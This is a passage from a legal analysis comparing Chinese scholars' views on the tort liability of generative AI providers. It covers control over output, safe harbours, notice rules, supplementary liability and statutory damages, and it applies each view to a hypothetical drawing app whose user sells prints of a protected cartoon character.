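Xiong wants the law to treat AI platforms as intermediaries. He or she cites the 2018 article in only one footnote, describing courts' demands for a higher duty of care as partly public law encroaching on private law. Xiong evidently agrees with Yao on this, but does not discuss the firewall or the exemption.

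Cheng, who regards AI output as the provider's own act, twice cites a later article by Yao, *生成式人工智能搜索服务提供者侵权免责制度* ("Exempting generative AI search providers from liability for infringement"), published in the *Global Law Review* in 2025. One citation is a general reference on how AI search works. The other is for Yao's view that AI search providers are not technical intermediaries and so do not qualify for the existing safe harbour. A traditional search engine returns links, whereas an AI search model edits and reworks even the material it takes from other websites. Cheng sets Yao's view beside several competing ones and then reaches the same conclusion about generative AI in general. Judging by its title, Yao's article may also propose another exemption for AI search, but Cheng does not report one.

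The two articles are consistent. In 2018 Yao asked which public rules a judge may use to prove fault, while the 2025 article is about who produces the content. Someone can believe that a provider produces its own answers and still object when a judge finds the provider careless for breaking a rule that protects somebody else.

Neither citation amounts to a debate with Yao. The positions below are separate answers to the same problem, not replies.

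### Whether the provider makes the content

Cheng's argument rests mainly on the developer's control over the output. The developer chooses the training data and arranges for people or software to label it, and careless or biased labels carry over into the output. The developer also chooses the algorithm and the training goals, which set the probabilities by which the model composes a reply. The user's prompt matters too, but Cheng thinks a company this closely involved cannot be a neutral carrier. Cheng also argues that because Chinese regulations already require providers to improve their data, check outputs and correct their models, the law must regard the output as something they control.

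That second argument derives a company's position in private law from its duties to the state, and Yao's 2018 firewall was meant to stop judges from reasoning in much the same way. Cheng's rule that breaching a legal duty counts as negligence extends to regulatory duties, provided they are meant to make output accurate or keep harmful content out of it. Yao's test is stricter because the rule must also protect people like the claimant. Cheng's list of regulations includes the requirement to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, so a public duty to review could be used to show negligence in private lawsuits. Cheng limits this effect by treating these as duties to take certain steps, so a provider that has taken them is not in breach merely because the model still produced a falsehood.

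The control argument fits a developer much better than a deployer. Cheng acknowledges that the provider may be a company that only operates somebody else's model, but such a company usually had no control over the data, labels or algorithm.

Xiong sees the platform as passive, and argues that existing legal categories have covered new kinds of platform before. American courts extended the rules for online storage to file-sharing software, marketplaces and video sites. When the European Union imposed stricter copyright duties in 2019, it applied them to a subset of storage services. Xiong wants China to do the same, because AI is changing too fast for good legislation and China seldom amends its copyright law. The closest comparisons are with storage services and search engines. A search engine answers queries it could not have predicted, and nobody expects it to vet every result in advance.

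On this approach, a platform "should have known" of an infringement if it steered users towards infringing prompts. Otherwise, whether it should have known depends on what it could realistically detect and prevent. Xiong would not require the platform to adjust the model in advance, because nobody can yet explain why a model sometimes reproduces a protected work.

The comparison with search is weakest because the model writes the answer itself, as Yao pointed out in 2025. Xiong accepts that the output is new but does not think the difference is large enough to need a new rule.

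Cheng and Xiong disagree partly because they have different wrongs in mind. Cheng writes about defamation, where the user may have asked an innocent question and nobody else made the false statement. Xiong writes about copyright, where the user often asks for the protected character and then decides what to do with it. Cheng does blame users who misuse a system. In Cheng's view, a user who asks for a story in which a named person commits a robbery, and then forwards it without saying that it is fiction, may be liable, but the company should not be. Cheng also describes a Beijing Internet Court case in which a user turned another person's WeChat profile photo into sexualised cartoons and posted one in a group chat they shared. The court called the software a tool and held the user liable.

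Some scholars take positions in between. Cheng reports that Xu argued in 2023 against classing generative AI providers as content providers, partly because they have less control over what appears and partly because Chinese law has few tort rules for content providers. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* ("The tort liability of generative AI service providers") proposes a "new type" of network service provider that is liable for fault and must both respond to complaints and prevent harm. The Hangzhou court used a similar label.

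### Paying what the user cannot

Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* ("The indirect liability of generative AI service providers and its limits"), argues that a provider is both a content producer and a platform manager, and owes a duty to keep others safe, which includes reviewing content. In Yang's view, a provider that fails in that duty normally bears supplementary liability.

Chinese law already uses this idea for places such as hotels. If poor security lets an attacker injure a guest, the attacker must pay. The hotel covers some or all of what the guest cannot collect from the attacker, in proportion to its own fault, and can then claim that money back from the attacker. Yang Xianbin's scheme treats the AI provider like the hotel and the user like the attacker.

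The provider loses this protection if it knew or should have known about the infringement. It is then jointly liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from either party, and a court might add punitive damages. Yang Xianbin would also bar the provider from recovering anything from the user in some cases where it failed in a "double" duty to review. This bar would apply when the source material or the user's input was unlawful, the output was also unlawful, and the user harmed a third party by spreading it.

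This position is the furthest of these from Yao's in 2018, because it makes the duty to review part of private law. It also seems unstable, since a company that must check everything can hardly deny that it should have noticed a famous character, and joint liability could easily become the norm. Yao had the same worry about the Tudou case.

### What a notice requires

A video site can deal with a pirated copy of a film by removing it, but a chatbot's answer is harder to remove because the same question may produce it again. Xu (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* ("Applying the notice rule to infringement by generative AI"), argues that a notice should therefore oblige the provider to prevent the chatbot from repeating the answer.

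Xu reads the Chinese notice rule as a ground for holding a company liable, not as an exemption, and so would apply it to AI directly, without Xiong's analogy. The dispute with Cheng is therefore smaller than it looks, because neither thinks the rule shields providers from liability.

A complainant could identify the content with a screenshot or a record of the conversation. The complainant would not have to be the person whose rights the content infringed, because that person may never have used the service. The provider could warn users or restrict those who deliberately draw out harmful content. If the content can no longer be generated, the provider would have to tell the complainant.

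The scope of the duty to prevent a repeat would depend on the business and the state of the technology, and Xu would end the duty after a certain time. A time limit would save providers from maintaining an ever-growing list of blocks. But it would be hard on a victim if the next version of the model again attributed a false criminal record to them.

Xiong proposes more modest measures for copyright. Filters on video sites compare each upload with a reference copy, and Xiong doubts that this works for AI-generated pictures, which come out differently every time. Xiong would instead have the provider label contested output as possibly infringing and give users a way to dispute a notice. A label would do little for the owner of a character, since people could still copy the picture.

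Even when a provider is liable, Xu would keep damages low. For harm to reputation, privacy and similar rights, the Civil Code requires judges to consider the parties' occupations, the reach of the harm, the degree of fault and the purpose of the conduct. Xu argues that all of these favour the provider, because the state encourages the industry, usually only one user sees the reply, the company is at most negligent, and offering a chatbot is legitimate. The limited audience is a good reason for a small award because it affects how much harm the victim suffered, whereas the state's support for the industry has no bearing on that harm.

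Xu thinks damages should be low but not zero. Victims can rarely prove the amount of their loss, so he proposes fixed statutory damages for these claims. Taiwan's data protection law already allows 500 to 20,000 New Taiwan dollars per person per incident. Mainland legislators heard a proposal for 500 to 1,000 yuan per person when they drafted the personal information law, but rejected it for fear that one large leak would produce a huge total. Xu thinks chatbots are less likely to produce such a total, because they generate falsehoods in answer to individual questions and few victims will sue.

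### Proposals for new rules

In *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建* ("A two-stage safe harbour for copyright infringement by generative AI"), Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024) propose a new safe harbour with separate conditions for training and for output. A developer could train on copyrighted works without first asking permission if it disclosed information about its training, respected any rights that owners had reserved, did not profit directly from the works and paid into some form of collective compensation. It would not have to make the model unlearn a work afterwards.

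At the output stage, a provider would need a complaints system. It would also have to remove duplicate works from the data, reduce overfitting (a model's tendency to memorise its training examples), hinder users who try to provoke copying, and filter works when owners ask. These conditions make sense only if engineers already know some of the causes of copying and can address them. Xiong assumes engineers don't know the causes. If Huang and Yang are right, Xiong excuses developers from precautions they could take.

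Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构* ("Rebuilding the safe harbour for generative AI providers by type"), sort output by how far it departs from what the user put in:

- "Twin" content barely changes the input. The risk of infringement is high, so the provider must warn users and block infringing content promptly.
- "Accompanying" content expresses the input differently. The provider handles notices in graduated steps, with stronger measures against repeat infringement.
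- "Native" content transforms the input creatively. The provider is responsible only if it knows of a specific infringement.

Chinese academics have also written at least two unofficial drafts of an AI law. As Xu summarises them, Article 85 of one, the scholars' draft, would presume fault when "critical" AI causes harm, so the company would have to prove it had taken proper care. For other AI, the victim would have to prove fault, as is usual. The second, an expert draft called the Model AI Law 2.0, would presume fault more generally. Xu's summary does not cover how the scholars' draft would divide liability among developers, providers and users.

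A presumption of fault would help most where the evidence is inside the company, as with the job applicant and the invented fraud conviction. Some scholars would go further and hold providers liable without fault, and Xu lists one of Xu's own earlier articles under that view. Companies could bear such a rule more easily if damages were as low as Xu now recommends.

### A drawing app and a protected character

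Suppose a small firm builds a drawing app on another company's image model. A user types in the name of a famous cartoon character, gets a good likeness and sells prints of it online. A court puts the copyright owner's loss at 50,000 yuan, but the user has only 20,000. The firm had received no notice of infringement before the sales.

The user is liable on any view, because selling copies of a protected character without permission infringes copyright whatever drew them. The dispute is over the missing 30,000 yuan. Applied to these facts, the positions come out roughly as follows:

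| Position | What the firm pays | What the firm can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Xianbin | Part or all of the 30,000 yuan, in line with its fault; jointly liable for the full 50,000 if it should have known | What it paid as supplementary liability, from the user, unless the bar on recovery applies |
| Xiong | Nothing, unless it steered users towards such prompts or could realistically have detected and prevented the infringement | Usually nothing to recover |
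| Xu | At most a modest sum for carelessly generating the picture, and nothing for the user's sales | No need to recover, since each pays for the harm it caused |
| Cheng, extended from defamation to copyright | Damages if it was at fault, judged by what the technology allowed | Depends on how the court divides fault between firm and user |
| Huang and Yang | Probably nothing, if it meets the output conditions | Depends on the general rules for shared liability |
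| Wang and Gu | Probably nothing, if the picture counts as "native" content | Depends on the general rules for shared liability |

Under Yang Xianbin's ordinary rule, a court that put the firm's share at a fifth of the loss would order it to pay 10,000 yuan, leaving the owner 20,000 short. The firm could try to recover its 10,000 from the user, who has no money left. If the firm should have recognised the character, the owner could collect everything from the firm. The Civil Code would then let the firm claim back from the user whatever it had paid beyond its own share, but the user could not pay that either.

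If unlicensed training images count as an unlawful source, the bar on recovery might prevent the firm from claiming from the person who made money from the prints, even though another company chose the training data.

Wang and Gu's categories have a different problem. They depend on how much the model adds to the user's input, but what matters in copyright law is how close the output is to the protected work. The user supplied only the character's name, and the model turned it into a detailed picture. Because the model added so much, the picture seems to be "native" content, which gives the firm the lightest duties. If the user had uploaded a still of the character and asked for small changes, the firm would have the heaviest duties, even though the two pictures might be equally close copies of the original.

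Huang and Yang's conditions are hard for a small firm to meet alone. It can run a complaints system and block names, but only the model developer can remove duplicates from the training data or reduce overfitting. Unless the conditions applied separately to each company, the firm's protection would depend on a supplier whose work it cannot inspect.

Xiong and Xu would reach a different result if the owner reported the picture and the firm did nothing. The Civil Code's notice rule would then make the firm jointly liable with the user for the additional loss. Xu would also expect the firm to stop its app from drawing the character again, as far as the technology allows.

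These scholars are least definite about the liability of the model developer, the party most likely to have money. Cheng's argument from control supports holding the developer liable, but Cheng applies it to providers in general. Xu expressly leaves open which company in the chain should pay. The firm would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer, which a large developer is likely to have written in its own favour.

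Yao's 2018 article and the argument Cheng reports from 2025 cover only part of the case. The 2025 argument was about search, but it seems to apply at least as well to a drawing app, whose model produces the entire picture. If Yao accepts that extension, the firm could not use the existing safe harbour as a technical intermediary, and Yao would be closer to Cheng than to Xiong on who makes the content. Yao would still be closer to Xiong on how to prove fault, assuming the firewall stands. As in the Guangzhou case, the owner would need either a rule that protects copyright owners or proof of carelessness that does not depend on any rule.
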